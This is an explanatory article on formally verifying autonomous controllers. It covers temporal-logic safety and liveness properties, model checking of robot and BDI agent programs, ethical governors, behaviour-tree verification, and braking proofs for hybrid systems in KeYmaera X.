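# Formal verification of autonomous controllers and the limits of checking behaviour against a specification

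## What it means to verify a controller against a specification

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system meets a written requirement. Engineers first applied it to programs and circuits. Over the past two decades, researchers have extended it to autonomous systems such as driverless cars, inspection drones and software agents, which act without a person approving each move. They usually verify the controller, the component that chooses the system's next action from what it senses and remembers. A verified controller stays within its stated bounds in every situation that a mathematical model allows, including those nobody thought to test.

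People want to verify a growing range of properties. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop of robotics and verification researchers, lists fairness between agents alongside safety and security, and adds a broad class of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural properties. That class would include the golden rule, the principle of treating others as one would want to be treated in their place. Whether anyone can write such a rule precisely enough to check depends on what checking involves. A small example with two robots can show most of this.

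### A claim with three parts

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) describe the standard procedure in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*. The verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and returns yes or no. A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, an execution that shows how the property fails. For a controller, the full claim is that this controller C, in this environment model E, satisfies this specification φ. Logicians write this as C, E ⊨ φ, where ⊨ means "satisfies".

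The environment model is the mathematical description of everything outside the controller that the proof takes as given. For a driverless car, it covers the road, the other traffic and the car's own brakes. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) explains that writing it out separately makes the proof's assumptions explicit. Engineers often let the environment model include more behaviour than the real world can produce, to make the proof conservative. Seshia and his co-authors note that this works well for device drivers, but doubt that it would work for rush-hour traffic, where even listing the relevant variables may be impossible.

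A run is one complete sequence of states that the controller and its environment can pass through. Runs are infinite by convention, so if a system stops, its last state repeats. A specification is a formula that classifies each run as acceptable or unacceptable, though some specifications classify whole sets of runs instead. The controller satisfies the specification when every run the environment model allows is acceptable.

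### Two robots at a one-lane passage

Robots A and B stand at opposite ends of a passage wide enough for one. Each robot is waiting, inside or done, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 joint states, written here as pairs with A's condition first. Every run starts at (waiting, waiting). At each step, one robot acts or both act at once, and each robot that acts senses the joint state from just before the step. A robot that acts while inside leaves at the far end and is done, and it stays done. All of this is part of the environment model; the controller decides only whether a waiting robot goes in.

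Two requirements seem reasonable. The robots must never be inside together, and both must get across. To state them one needs a notation for time, which temporal logic provides. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), in *Model Checking*, credit the computer scientist Amir Pnueli with the idea of using it for programs that run on without end. The operator G, "always", is true of a run if the condition after it holds in every state from now on. The operator F, "eventually", is true if the condition holds now or in at least one later state. Let inA mean that A is inside and doneA that A is done, and likewise for B. The requirements become:

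G ¬(inA ∧ inB): at every moment, it is not the case that both robots are inside.

F (doneA ∧ doneB): at some moment, both robots are done.

The G formula here expresses a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. A finite part of a run is enough to show a violation, because the recording can stop at the moment both robots are inside. The F formula expresses a liveness property, a requirement that something good eventually happens. No finite part of a run can show a violation of this property, because the robots might still cross after the recording ends. Lamport introduced the two terms for programs in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). Much later, Lamport described safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do.

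The first operator in a formula does not determine whether it expresses a safety or a liveness property. For example, G (waitA → F inA), or "always, if A is waiting then eventually A is inside", is a liveness property even though it begins with G. "Both robots are done within 100 steps" is a safety property, even though it seems to require progress, because a recording of 100 steps can refute it.

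### How a search finds the collision

Take a simple controller first, and install it in both robots: enter if the passage is empty. Call it the eager controller.

Model checking is an automatic search of all reachable states of a model, ending in a proof or a counterexample. Merz, in *An introduction to model checking*, gives the basic procedure for a condition that must hold in every state. The program keeps a record of the states it has found and a queue of states still to examine. It takes the next state from the queue and tests the condition. If the condition fails, the search stops; otherwise the program adds to the queue every successor it has not yet found. With eager robots the search is short:

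| State examined | Both inside? | New states for the queue |
|---|---|---|
| (waiting, waiting) | no | (inside, waiting), (waiting, inside), (inside, inside) |
| (inside, waiting) | no | (done, waiting) |
| (waiting, inside) | no | (waiting, done) |
| (inside, inside) | yes | none: the search stops |

The tool then prints the path from the start to the bad state, which is a single step from (waiting, waiting) to (inside, inside). Both robots sensed an empty passage and went in. Because the queue holds states in order of their distance from the start, the tool finds a shortest path to the collision, which makes the counterexample easy to read. According to Clarke and colleagues, some people use model checking only for its counterexamples.

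Real models are larger, but the procedure is the same. In Merz's example of a lift serving six floors, the model checker SPIN checked 194,556 states in under ten seconds and confirmed that the lift never leaves its range of floors and never passes a floor with a pending request. Each extra floor increases the computation required about tenfold.

Testing could easily miss the collision. Suppose that the robots act at the same instant in one start out of a thousand. The probability that a hundred trials all succeed is then 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent, and if they do, the eager controller goes into service. Lamport pointed out that programs running side by side can interleave their steps in so many ways that exhaustive testing is impossible. In *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) similarly judge testing and simulation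 insufficient on their own for robots. Liveness is even harder to test, because someone who watches two motionless robots for an hour cannot tell whether the controller is slow or will never move them.

Still, a test runs on the actual machine, while a proof is about a model of it. Merz warns that if the model is only approximate, a successful search no longer guarantees a correct system, and a reported error may come from the model. He therefore recommends using model checking in addition to ordinary quality procedures, not as a replacement for them.

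In the passage example, the result depends on the environment model. If we remove the simultaneous step, so that only one robot acts at a time, the search runs to its end, finds eight of the nine states, never reaches (inside, inside), and proves that the same eager controller satisfies the same safety formula. Which model is right depends on the robots' sensors and motors, and searching the model cannot settle it. Lamport's proofs rest on an explicit assumption of this kind, that reading or setting a shared variable is one indivisible operation.

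### Invariants

One can also prove a safety property without visiting every state, by using an invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. By induction, the invariant always holds, whether the model has nine states or infinitely many.

A second controller, the polite one, waits while the other robot is waiting and otherwise enters if the passage is empty. For two polite robots, "not both inside" is an invariant, even with simultaneous steps allowed. It holds at the start. A waiting robot enters only when the other is neither waiting nor inside, so the other must be done, and a done robot never enters again. No step therefore leads to (inside, inside). The same argument fails for eager robots because a simultaneous step can take them from the permitted state (waiting, waiting) directly to the forbidden state (inside, inside).

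Lamport's original example has the same structure. One process puts messages into a buffer with room for b of them, and another takes messages out. The proof must show that the number n of messages in the buffer always satisfies 0 ≤ n ≤ b. Lamport attaches a condition to each point in each process and shows that the process's own steps maintain these conditions. Systems with several actors need a further check that single-actor systems don't, which is that every condition one process relies on stays true whatever step the other takes. Eager robots fail this check because A's entry relies on the passage being empty, and B's entry at the same instant makes that false.

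Merz points out that a condition can be true in every reachable state and still fail to be an invariant in this sense. For polite robots, "nobody is inside" is true in every state they can reach. But in the state (waiting, done), which they never reach, A would enter, and that step breaks the condition. Replacing the condition with a stronger one, "both robots are waiting", repairs the proof, because the stronger condition holds at the start and every step preserves it.

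That repair gives away what is wrong with the polite controller. If both robots are waiting for ever, neither crosses.

### How a search finds the standstill

When the polite robots are at (waiting, waiting), each waits because the other is waiting. A step by A, B or both leads back to the same state. The safety search examines this one state and finds no collision, which proves that the robots never collide from there. A controller that never moves its robot would also pass, so a safety property alone is seldom a sufficient specification.

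No single state violates F (doneA ∧ doneB), so a tool cannot check it by looking for a bad state. Merz explains what tools do instead. The tool constructs an automaton from the negation of the formula. This is a small state machine that accepts exactly the runs on which the formula is false. The tool combines the automaton with the model and searches the combination for a reachable cycle that passes through an accepting state. In a finite model, if any run violates the formula, some violating run consists of a finite opening followed by a loop that repeats for ever. For the polite robots, the opening is empty and the loop is (waiting, waiting), which the tool prints as the counterexample.

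Some loops should not count against a controller. The environment model allows runs in which only A ever acts, and on those runs B does not cross however good its controller is. Lamport observes that such runs make no difference to safety but must be excluded before proving liveness. This is usually done with a fairness assumption, which requires only that each robot acts infinitely often, not that the robots get equal treatment. The polite robots stand still even under this assumption, because both act infinitely often and each action is to wait.

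A proof of liveness, unlike a proof of safety, needs a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever. In the robot example, a waiting robot scores 2, a robot inside scores 1 and a done robot scores 0. Two eager robots that act one at a time start with a total of 4. While the total is above 0, some robot's next action will always lower it, and the fairness assumption guarantees that this robot acts. The total therefore reaches 0, when both robots are done, whereas it stays at 4 for the polite robots.

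With the simultaneous step restored, the eager robots still satisfy the F formula, even on the run where they meet head-on, because nothing in the model prevents two robots inside the passage from driving through each other. The verdict is correct for the model, and only checking the safety formula reveals the problem. Controllers that take turns or give one robot priority can satisfy both formulas, but they raise a question about equal treatment that neither formula covers.

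### Why these two kinds of property are enough, for single runs

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the informal definitions of safety and liveness exact. They treat a property P as a set of infinite sequences of states, and a program has the property if all its runs are in the set. P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that cannot be continued into a run in P. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states can be continued into a run in P.

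Many requirements are neither safety properties nor liveness properties. For example, "B stays out until A is done, and A does get done" combines a safety part (B does not enter before A is done) with a liveness part (A is eventually done). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property can be separated this way. Given any property P, let S be the smallest safety property that contains it, and let L be the set of all runs except those in S but outside P. The runs in both S and L are exactly those in P. If L were not a liveness property, some finite beginning would have no continuation in L, so all its continuations would lie in S but outside P. Deleting them from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contained P, which contradicts the choice of S.

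An engineer who can prove invariants and find falling quantities can make both kinds of argument needed for any requirement on single runs. The polite robots' standstill can be treated as either kind of failure. Alpern and Schneider class freedom from deadlock, a state in which the system can make no further progress, as a safety property, because a deadlock occurs at an identifiable point. An engineer who thought to specify "no deadlock" could therefore have caught the standstill with the simpler search.

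The theorem applies only to requirements that each run meets or fails on its own, and this limit matters for moral rules. The requirement "the controller would treat B the same way if A and B changed places" compares one run with another, and in general it can't be expressed as a set of acceptable single runs.

### The methods in use

Most verification uses one of four families of methods. Model checking needs no human guidance once the model exists, but n components with m states each can have as many as mⁿ joint states. Theorem proving establishes invariants and similar facts by logical deduction, usually with a person directing a proof assistant, and can handle infinitely many states. Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every position and speed a moving system can reach from given starting conditions, then checks that this set does not overlap the forbidden region. Run-time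 monitoring checks only the run in progress. It can detect a violated safety property immediately but, for the reason given above, can never establish that an "eventually" property has failed.

Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, counted the methods used in 181 papers published between 2007 and 2024. Model checking appears in 130 of them, run-time verification in 24 and theorem proving in 18, while 31 papers combine methods. This ranking needs some caution, because the search terms included those three methods but not the alternatives. Temporal logic is the most common language for the properties, appearing in 90 papers, with probabilistic versions in another 21. For controllers learned from data, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes a trade-off in which checking a discrete abstraction of the environment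 is the most formal approach but scales worst. Reachability analysis falls in between. Certificate functions, whose values along a path guarantee a particular property, scale best but are the most specific.

Combining proof with runtime monitoring is a natural way to address the gap between a model and the real system. Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, studied the part of Autoware, an open-source driving platform, that steers a car along a planned path. Ishii used the proof assistant KeYmaera X to prove safety and liveness for a simplified model, then monitored simulated drives of the real software to see how far it stayed within the model's assumptions. The software came within roughly 0.2 to 0.4 metres of its target positions and 0.8 metres per second of its target speeds. The liveness theorem proves only that *some*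 run of the model reaches the target, so it is weaker than the F formula used for the robots, which requires *every* run to do so. The evidence that the software does arrive therefore comes from the monitored drives.

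## Checking the decisions of a rule-based agent program

Ishii had to monitor the driving software because the theorem covered only a simplified model of it. A model checker can partly avoid this problem by running the real program. Checking all of a robot's software this way is infeasible because it handles continuous sensor values and motor movements. It becomes feasible to check the important decisions if engineers move them into a separate program that handles only discrete facts, such as "the passage is empty" or "a thruster is broken".

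*Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes an uncrewed aircraft with an autopilot that can fly to a given destination. The decision-making program acts only when the aircraft needs a different destination or something goes wrong. Engineers can already analyse autopilots mathematically and test hardware, so the decision-making program is the part left for formal verification.

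### Beliefs, goals and plans

The decision-maker is often a belief-desire-intention (BDI) program. The terms come from the philosophy of action, but here they refer to data structures. A belief is an entry in the program's list of facts about itself and its surroundings. A goal is a condition the program should bring about, and an intention is a goal together with the steps selected to reach it.

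The programmer writes plans. In the BDI language Gwendolen, a plan has a trigger, a guard and a body. The eager robot from the one-lane passage needs only one, given here in simplified notation:

get across : believes(passage empty) ← enter

The trigger is the goal of getting across, the guard is the belief that the passage is empty, and the body is the command to enter.

Gwendolen's interpreter repeats a reasoning cycle. It first turns new sensor reports into beliefs and reads any messages from other agents. It then picks an intention to work on and looks for a plan whose trigger matches and whose guard is true. Finally, it carries out the next step of the plan's body, which may change a belief, set a further goal or send a command to the motors. If the eager robot's sensors detect an occupied passage, no plan applies, so the goal stays on the list and the robot waits.

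### How AJPF explores the program

Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) is a model checker for BDI programs. It runs Gwendolen's interpreter, which is a Java program, on a modified Java virtual machine that can save its state at a choice point, follow one option, then go back and follow another. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, point out that AJPF therefore checks the same code the agent will run in operation.

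The program still needs perceptions to react to, so Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2014), in *Practical verification of decision-making in agent-based autonomous systems*, replace the outside world with a small piece of Java code that supplies them at random. AJPF explores every possible outcome of each random choice. To identify the possible perceptions, the researchers read the code that converts sensor data into facts and list every fact it can produce. They leave the combinations unrestricted, so in a study of cruise control AJPF explored cases in which the driver brakes and accelerates at once, which a faulty sensor could report.

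The properties combine "always" and "eventually" with operators that inspect the agent's data: whether it believes a fact, has a goal, intends to achieve it, or has just performed an action. One property of the eager robot is:

G (does(enter) → believes(passage empty))

AJPF checks the property "Whenever the robot enters, it believes that the passage is empty" by trying both perceptions. If the passage appears empty, the robot forms the belief and enters, which satisfies the property. If it appears occupied, the robot does not enter, so the property still holds. If the programmer had forgotten the guard, the robot would have entered without the belief in the occupied case, and AJPF would have returned that run as a counterexample.

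Intentions allow properties about what an agent tries to do. Dennis and colleagues give this example for a robot that searches rubble after an earthquake:

believes(found human) → F (believes(human free) ∨ intends(free human))

The formula requires that a robot that believes it has found a trapped person eventually either believes that the person is free or intends to free them. It doesn't require the rescue to succeed.

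### What the proof is about

Two eager robots that both satisfy the entry formula still collide when they act at the same instant, because each believes the passage is empty. A broken sensor that always reports "empty" would not change the proof either, because the program would be the same.

The researchers deliberately limit verification to what the agent believes and intends. The usual safety property, G ¬bad, requires that nothing bad ever happens in the world. Dennis and colleagues replace it with G believes(¬bad), which refers only to the beliefs in the agent's memory. Fisher, Dennis and Webster add the condition that the agent never intends to achieve anything it believes would eventually lead to a bad outcome. A proof of these properties shows that the agent never chooses what it believes to be wrong, but not that its beliefs are true.

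They defend the choice partly on practical grounds. Nobody can model the real world exactly, so a guarantee about effects would depend on assumptions hidden in the model. They also compare the agent with a human pilot. People who certify aircraft usually assume that a pilot with the right information will try to fly safely, and they don't analyse the pilot's choices further. Certifiers can analyse a program's choices, and can also distinguish a robot that causes harm by accident from one that causes it knowingly.

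The comparison with a pilot is weak because a pilot may doubt a strange instrument reading, whereas a BDI program will check one only if someone has written a plan for it. Fisher, Dennis and Webster agree that the accuracy of the program's beliefs needs its own analysis, which they leave to other methods.

Adding assumptions makes it possible to prove results about the world. For the search robot, AJPF proved that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it eventually believes it has visited every square of its grid. Dennis and colleagues then assumed that the sensors are accurate, the motors work and the human stays still. A logic tool derived from these premises that the robot finds the human. The proof fails without the assumption that the human stays still, because the human might always be in a different square from the robot.

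They treat teams the same way. They check a searching robot and a rubble-lifting robot separately, then combine the results, assuming that every message arrives. For the passage robots, the corresponding assumption would be that once one robot enters, the other stays out until the first has left. Simultaneous steps make that assumption false for eager robots, but a proof that stated it explicitly would at least show an engineer where to look.

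### Running times, and the bugs that testing missed

Dennis and colleagues applied the method to the search robot, to satellites flying in formation and to a car's cruise control:

| Program | Property | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search robot, 3 × 3 grid | If it believes it can leave, it believes that it has found the human or that the area is empty | 52 | 31 s |
| Search robot, 6 × 6 grid | The same | 187 | 14 min 6 s |
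| Satellite without faults | If planning and movement succeed, it eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 12 s |
| Satellite whose three thrusters can fail | The same, except that it may instead believe a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| Cruise control, one lane | It accelerates only if it believes the distance ahead is safe | 7,127 | 6 min 57 s |
| Cruise control, several lanes | It changes lane only if it believes that side is safe | 8,366 | 23 min 19 s |

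These searches are small and slow. In the larger satellite check, AJPF checked about 3.5 states per second, whereas SPIN checked more than 19,000 per second for Merz's lift. The machines and models differ, but most of the gap is due to AJPF running real code, which means executing an interpreter to produce each new state. The cruise control result also takes the safe distance as given, leaving that calculation to a separate proof about physical motion.

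The satellite study gives the best evidence that verification is worth the effort. The team tested the software in simulation and on physical satellite models before verifying it. Model checking then exposed cases in which information changes very quickly, such as a report of a newly broken thruster arriving after the satellite has already abandoned its manoeuvre. The programmers added plans to handle these cases. Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe another bug from the satellite work, in which a request to move that arrived during a repair could make a satellite try to go to two places at once.

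### Uncrewed aircraft and the rules of the air

Regulators want evidence that an uncrewed aircraft behaves at least as well as one with a pilot. Webster, Fisher and colleagues took their requirements from the Rules of the Air, which the UK's Civil Aviation Authority publishes for pilots. They modelled a basic controller and checked it with SPIN, then wrote a more advanced one in Gwendolen and checked it with AJPF. Fisher, Dennis and Webster give three of the rules with their translations:

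- Two aircraft that approach head-on, with a danger of collision, must each turn right: G (believes(object approaching) → believes(direction right)).
- Near an aerodrome, an aircraft makes its turns to the left unless told otherwise: G (believes(changing heading) ∧ believes(near aerodrome) ∧ ¬believes(told otherwise) → ¬believes(direction right)).
- An aircraft may not taxi without permission: G (believes(taxiing) → believes(clearance given)).

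The agent passed all three checks. The researchers chose a few of the aviation authority's rules and translated them into formulas, and nobody ranked any harms. AJPF compared the program with these formulas but could not check whether they matched the original rules. For instance, the first rule applies only when there is a danger of collision, but its formula omits that condition, so the unit that raises the alert would have to apply it.

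The first two formulas can also conflict. Suppose an aircraft is turning near an aerodrome, has no special instructions and meets another aircraft head-on. One formula requires it to go right and the other forbids it. An agent can satisfy both only if it never holds all those beliefs at the same time. Fisher, Dennis and Webster note that verification can reveal inconsistencies in the rules, which may be as useful to a regulator as the proof. *Generating certification evidence for autonomous unmanned aircraft* later extended this work with 23 properties drawn from the rules and from notions of good airmanship, and combined model checking with flight simulation.

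### Governors that rank harms

When every available action harms someone, a list of prohibitions cannot determine which one to take. Several researchers have therefore built governors, components that compare a robot's options and discard those that rank worse. Such rankings are simpler than the golden rule, which requires the agent to consider the other party's position.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, verified a governor called a consequence engine. In their scenario, two people are walking towards a hole, and a robot can divert them by getting in the way. The engine simulates each action open to the robot and scores the outcome for each party, for example 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall. It keeps the actions with the lowest total for the humans, then narrows these to the ones with the lowest total for the robot. The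 robot takes the remaining action that brings it closest to its goal.

On a 5 × 5 grid, AJPF could not prove that nobody falls, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and the person. It did prove a weaker property for each person, that if the robot believes the person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that the person has fallen. A probabilistic model checker calculated that the second person falls in about 72 per cent of cases. The robot's first move always took it to a far corner, from which it could not reach the second person in time.

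The researchers also checked the engine on its own, with four abstract actions. Each action could have any combination of four bad outcomes (a fall or a collision, for the human or the robot), which makes 2¹⁶ = 65,536 cases. Using AJPF, they proved that the engine selects an action that drops a human into the hole only if every other action would do the same. They also proved that it selects an action that drops the robot into the hole only if every alternative would do the same or harm a human, even if only in a collision.

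The engine would destroy the robot to keep a person from being bumped. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield acknowledge that this priority may sometimes be wrong and that their language cannot express exceptions to it. The researchers supplied the ranking, and AJPF checked only whether the engine followed it. An engine that put robots before humans would also pass if AJPF checked it against that ranking.

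Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, put a governor on a NAO, a small humanoid robot, with a second NAO playing the human. The governor simulates each proposed task before the robot carries it out. If every task would leave the human too close to danger, it generates three more that would intercept the human. It then ranks all the tasks, first by the human's distance from danger, then by how well they fulfil any order the human has given, and last by the robot's distance from danger. This ranking follows Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which the researchers use only as a familiar test case. In one trial, the human ordered the robot to go to a dangerous object and then set off towards it too. The robot blocked the human's path and then obeyed the order.

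For the proof, the team automatically translated the governor's Python rules into a model for AJPF, and let the environment supply every possible result of comparing one task with another. With two tasks, the model had 1,192 states, and each law took between 43 and 52 seconds to verify. With three tasks, they gave up after a week. They then assumed that if the first task beats the second and the second beats the third, the first also beats the third. This assumption cut the model to 1,708,076 states, and each law took between 64 and 76 hours to verify.

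The same assumption was needed for a liveness property, that the governor eventually selects some task. Without it, three tasks can outrank each other in a cycle, so none is best and the governor selects nothing.

Again, the proof shows that the program respects the order of the laws but doesn't test whether that order is good. It also leaves out the distances that determine how the laws apply in practice. In most of the trials, the robot counts as endangered within 1.5 metres of a dangerous object, and Bremner and colleagues note that a higher threshold would make it more self-protective. Since the model takes the result of each comparison as an input, the proof would be the same for any threshold. The researchers argue that checking three tasks is enough because the governor generates three, but in the rescue trials it compared five: the two objects in the arena and three interception points.

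A single ranking may not suit every situation. For *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021), Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues built JUNO, a smart-home agent whose values change with the context. Leaving the house normally has a small negative value, but during a fire that value becomes zero. JUNO combines HERA, a system that can reason with several ethical theories, with MCAPL, the software framework that contains AJPF.

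One version of JUNO adds up the benefits and costs of each action. Another first applies a test based on Kant, which rules out using someone as a means to a goal that does not benefit them. The two versions differ when noisy children disturb a parent. The first switches on the games console to keep the children quiet, whether the parent wants to watch television or wrap presents. The Kantian version switches it on only if the parent is wrapping presents, because the children benefit from those.

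AJPF proved the same safety property for both versions, over all sequences of contexts:

G (believes(fire) → F does(evacuate))

JUNO's design leaves the values to users and other stakeholders. Verification does test these values to some extent here, but it tests them only against another requirement that somebody chose to write. If a user changed the values so that the agent no longer evacuated in some situation, AJPF would return that situation as a counterexample. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues ask whose ethics such a system captures and whom the designers failed to consult, and point out that the same technique could encode unethical behaviour.

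### Behaviour trees and BehaVerify

Few robot engineers know BDI languages. Many use behaviour trees instead, which also keep high-level decisions in a readable set of rules. A behaviour tree runs from its root at each regular signal, called a "tick". Its leaves check conditions or perform actions, and each returns success, failure or "running". A sequence node runs its children in order for as long as they succeed, while a selector tries them in order until one returns success or "running". The eager controller is a sequence with two leaves, "is the passage empty?" and "enter".

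*BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool, released in full this year, that translates a behaviour tree, its environment and its specifications into input for the model checker nuXmv. The tool uses an encoding called fastforwarding, which turns a whole tick into one step. A straightforward translation would make every visit to a node a separate step, and each state would have to record the active node and what every leaf last returned. Fastforwarding works because each node runs at most once per tick, in an order fixed by the tree, so the encoder can express later values in terms of earlier ones. If a node adds 1 to x, the encoder writes x + 1 wherever a later node reads x. The encoding needs extra variables only for choices that the tree leaves open.

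Fastforwarding is much faster than the straightforward encoding. On a test tree with 263 nodes, checking one property took 0.11 seconds with fastforwarding and 53 seconds without it. The straightforward encoding exceeded the five-minute limit on every larger tree, while fastforwarding checked the same property on a 2,055-node tree in 2.24 seconds and another property in 154 seconds. The two encodings gave the same verdicts whenever both finished.

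The number of nodes is a poor guide to difficulty because, with fastforwarding, the size of the search depends mainly on the variables, and the test tree has very few. Checking a simple height limit took 87 seconds for a drone controller that had just over 30 nodes but tracked a three-dimensional position, and half a second for a rewritten version of it.

Serbinowska and colleagues also found a fault in the drone controller, which they had recreated from another team's published example. The drone should land whenever its battery is critical, but some nodes in the tree store an unfinished action and resume it at the next tick, skipping the battery checks. If the battery runs low and the drone starts to navigate in response, the controller can miss a later drop to "critical". The other team could have expressed the landing requirement in their tool, but their specification did not include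 it.

BehaVerify also accepts neural networks as leaves. If a network has few enough possible inputs, the tool can run it on every one and store the answers in a table. The work this takes grows with the number of inputs, not with the size of the network. For larger or continuous input ranges, the tool can write the network's layers into the model as formulas. The team used tables for a drone on a 10 × 10 grid, running each of two networks on all 10,000 combinations of position and goal. The networks had scored 100 and 99.95 per cent on their training data. nuXmv proved that both kept the drone away from obstacles, but only the network that scored 100 per cent always brought it to its goal, while the other could leave it hovering in one place for ever.

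BehaVerify can generate Python code from the same description that it verifies, and the team has run such code on underwater vehicles and quadcopters. The proof covers only the description, so engineers must also trust the code generator, whereas AJPF runs a Gwendolen program directly. Unlike a Gwendolen agent, a behaviour tree has no beliefs, so the property "the drone is never in an obstacle's square" refers to the drone's position in the environment model. In that model, nothing outside the tree changes during a tick and the drone moves one whole square at a time, which leaves out the momentum of a real quadcopter.

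## Proving and enforcing bounds on physical motion

A quadcopter's momentum keeps it moving after its controller commands a stop, so a proof about its motion must cover both the decision and the flight that follows. Engineers describe such machines as hybrid systems, which mix discrete decisions with continuous motion. The controller reads its sensors at intervals and sets an acceleration. Between readings, position and speed change smoothly, according to differential equations. A hybrid system has infinitely many states, so no model checker can check them one by one, but proof by invariant still works.

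### A braking proof

A car is driving straight at a stationary obstacle d metres ahead. Its speed is v, it can brake at b and accelerate at A, and its controller makes a new choice at least once every ε seconds. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved that such a vehicle never hits the obstacle if it accelerates only when

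d > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

and otherwise brakes or stands still.

The right-hand side is the distance the car needs if it accelerates for a whole cycle and then brakes to a stop. During the cycle it covers εv + Aε²/2 and its speed rises to v + Aε. Braking from a speed u takes u²/(2b) metres, so stopping takes another (v + Aε)²/(2b), which expands to v²/(2b) + (A/b)(εv + Aε²/2). Adding the two distances gives the formula.

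Suppose a car is travelling at v = 10 m/s, with braking b = 5 m/s² and maximum acceleration A = 2 m/s². If the control cycle lasts ε = 0.1 s, the car covers 1.0 m during the cycle and 10.4 m while braking from 10.2 m/s, so it needs 11.4 m. If ε = 1 s, it covers 11 m, reaches 12 m/s and needs another 14.4 m to stop. The total is 25.4 m, which is 14 m more than with the faster controller. The dynamic window algorithm, the obstacle-avoidance method that Mitsch and colleagues started from, leaves out the reaction time and would allow a speed of 10 m/s at 10 m from an obstacle.

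The proof uses the invariant d > v²/(2b), which means the car always has room to brake to a stop. Suppose this holds at the start. If the car then brakes for t seconds, it covers vt − bt²/2 metres and its stopping distance shrinks by the same amount, so the spare room stays constant. If it accelerates for t seconds, the distance it covers plus its new stopping distance equals the right-hand side of the formula with t in place of ε. That sum grows with t, so it is largest at the end of the cycle, and the controller has already checked that d exceeds this value. A stationary car stays where it is. The invariant therefore holds at every moment, including between decisions, and since v²/(2b) is never negative, d stays above zero.

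The same argument justifies the discrete model's assumption that a robot waiting to enter the one-lane passage stays outside. When a robot rolls towards the passage while the other is inside, the entrance serves as the obstacle, and a robot that preserves the invariant can always stop before it.

Mitsch and colleagues proved the result for robots that steer along circular arcs in two dimensions. They left b, A and ε as symbols, so one proof covers any braking strength and cycle time.

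Moving obstacles are harder because no controller can prevent a cyclist from riding into a parked car. Mitsch and colleagues therefore proved passive safety, which means that no collision happens while the robot is moving. An obstacle with top speed V can come closer by up to V(ε + (v + Aε)/b) before the robot stops, so a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s adds 3.2 m to the 11.4 m above. A passively safe robot may still stop where an oncoming vehicle cannot avoid it. A stronger version requires the robot to leave the other party enough room to react and brake. The researchers also proved liveness, which means that a robot under such restrictions can still reach waypoints and cross intersections.

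### Differential dynamic logic and KeYmaera X

These researchers wrote their models in differential dynamic logic (dL), a language for hybrid systems and for claims about them. With D standing for the distance in the braking formula, the claim about the car is:

d > v²/(2b) → [((a := −b ∪ (?v = 0; a := 0) ∪ (?d > D; a := A)); t := 0; {d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε})∗] d > 0

The part in square brackets is a program. The sign := sets a variable, ∪ separates alternatives, and a question mark discards any execution in which the condition after it is false. The car may always brake, may stay still if it is stationary, and may accelerate if d > D. The program then resets a clock t, and the curly brackets describe the motion, in which d falls at rate v and v changes at rate a. The motion can end at any moment but must end before the speed becomes negative or the clock passes ε. The star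 repeats the whole cycle any number of times.

The formula [α]P means P is true in every state where program α can stop. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares it to "always" in temporal logic, with the difference that the dL formula also contains the system it describes. The car's program can stop after any number of cycles and at any instant within a cycle, so a claim about every state where it can stop covers the whole drive. The formula ⟨α⟩P means P is true in at least one state where α can stop.

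KeYmaera X, the proof assistant from Ishii's study, breaks such a formula into smaller ones. A loop needs an invariant strong enough to imply the goal. The tool searches for one, but the user can also supply it. A choice between two programs requires a proof for each. Many equations of motion have no convenient solution, so the tool handles them with differential invariants, which are conditions whose rates of change guarantee that they stay true. The remaining formulas involve only arithmetic over the real numbers, which a procedure called quantifier elimination can always decide. The computation required grows steeply with the number of variables, so people spend much of their time simplifying the formulas.

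A small core of KeYmaera X checks every proof step, and researchers have verified its logic in two other proof assistants. *Chemical Case Studies in KeYmaera X* (2022) justifies this care by noting that many of the techniques in use had predecessors that turned out to be unsound, meaning they could "prove" false statements.

### Barrier certificates and reachable sets

Sometimes an engineer only needs to show that a system stays out of a forbidden region, and can do so with a single well-chosen function. A barrier certificate assigns a number B to each state. As Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) explain in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, it must satisfy three conditions for some level η:

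- B ≤ η in every initial state.
- B > η in every unsafe state.
- B never increases along any path the system can follow.

A system that starts with B at or below η then stays there, so it never becomes unsafe. Proving this doesn't require solving the equations of motion, because the rate of change of B follows directly from them.

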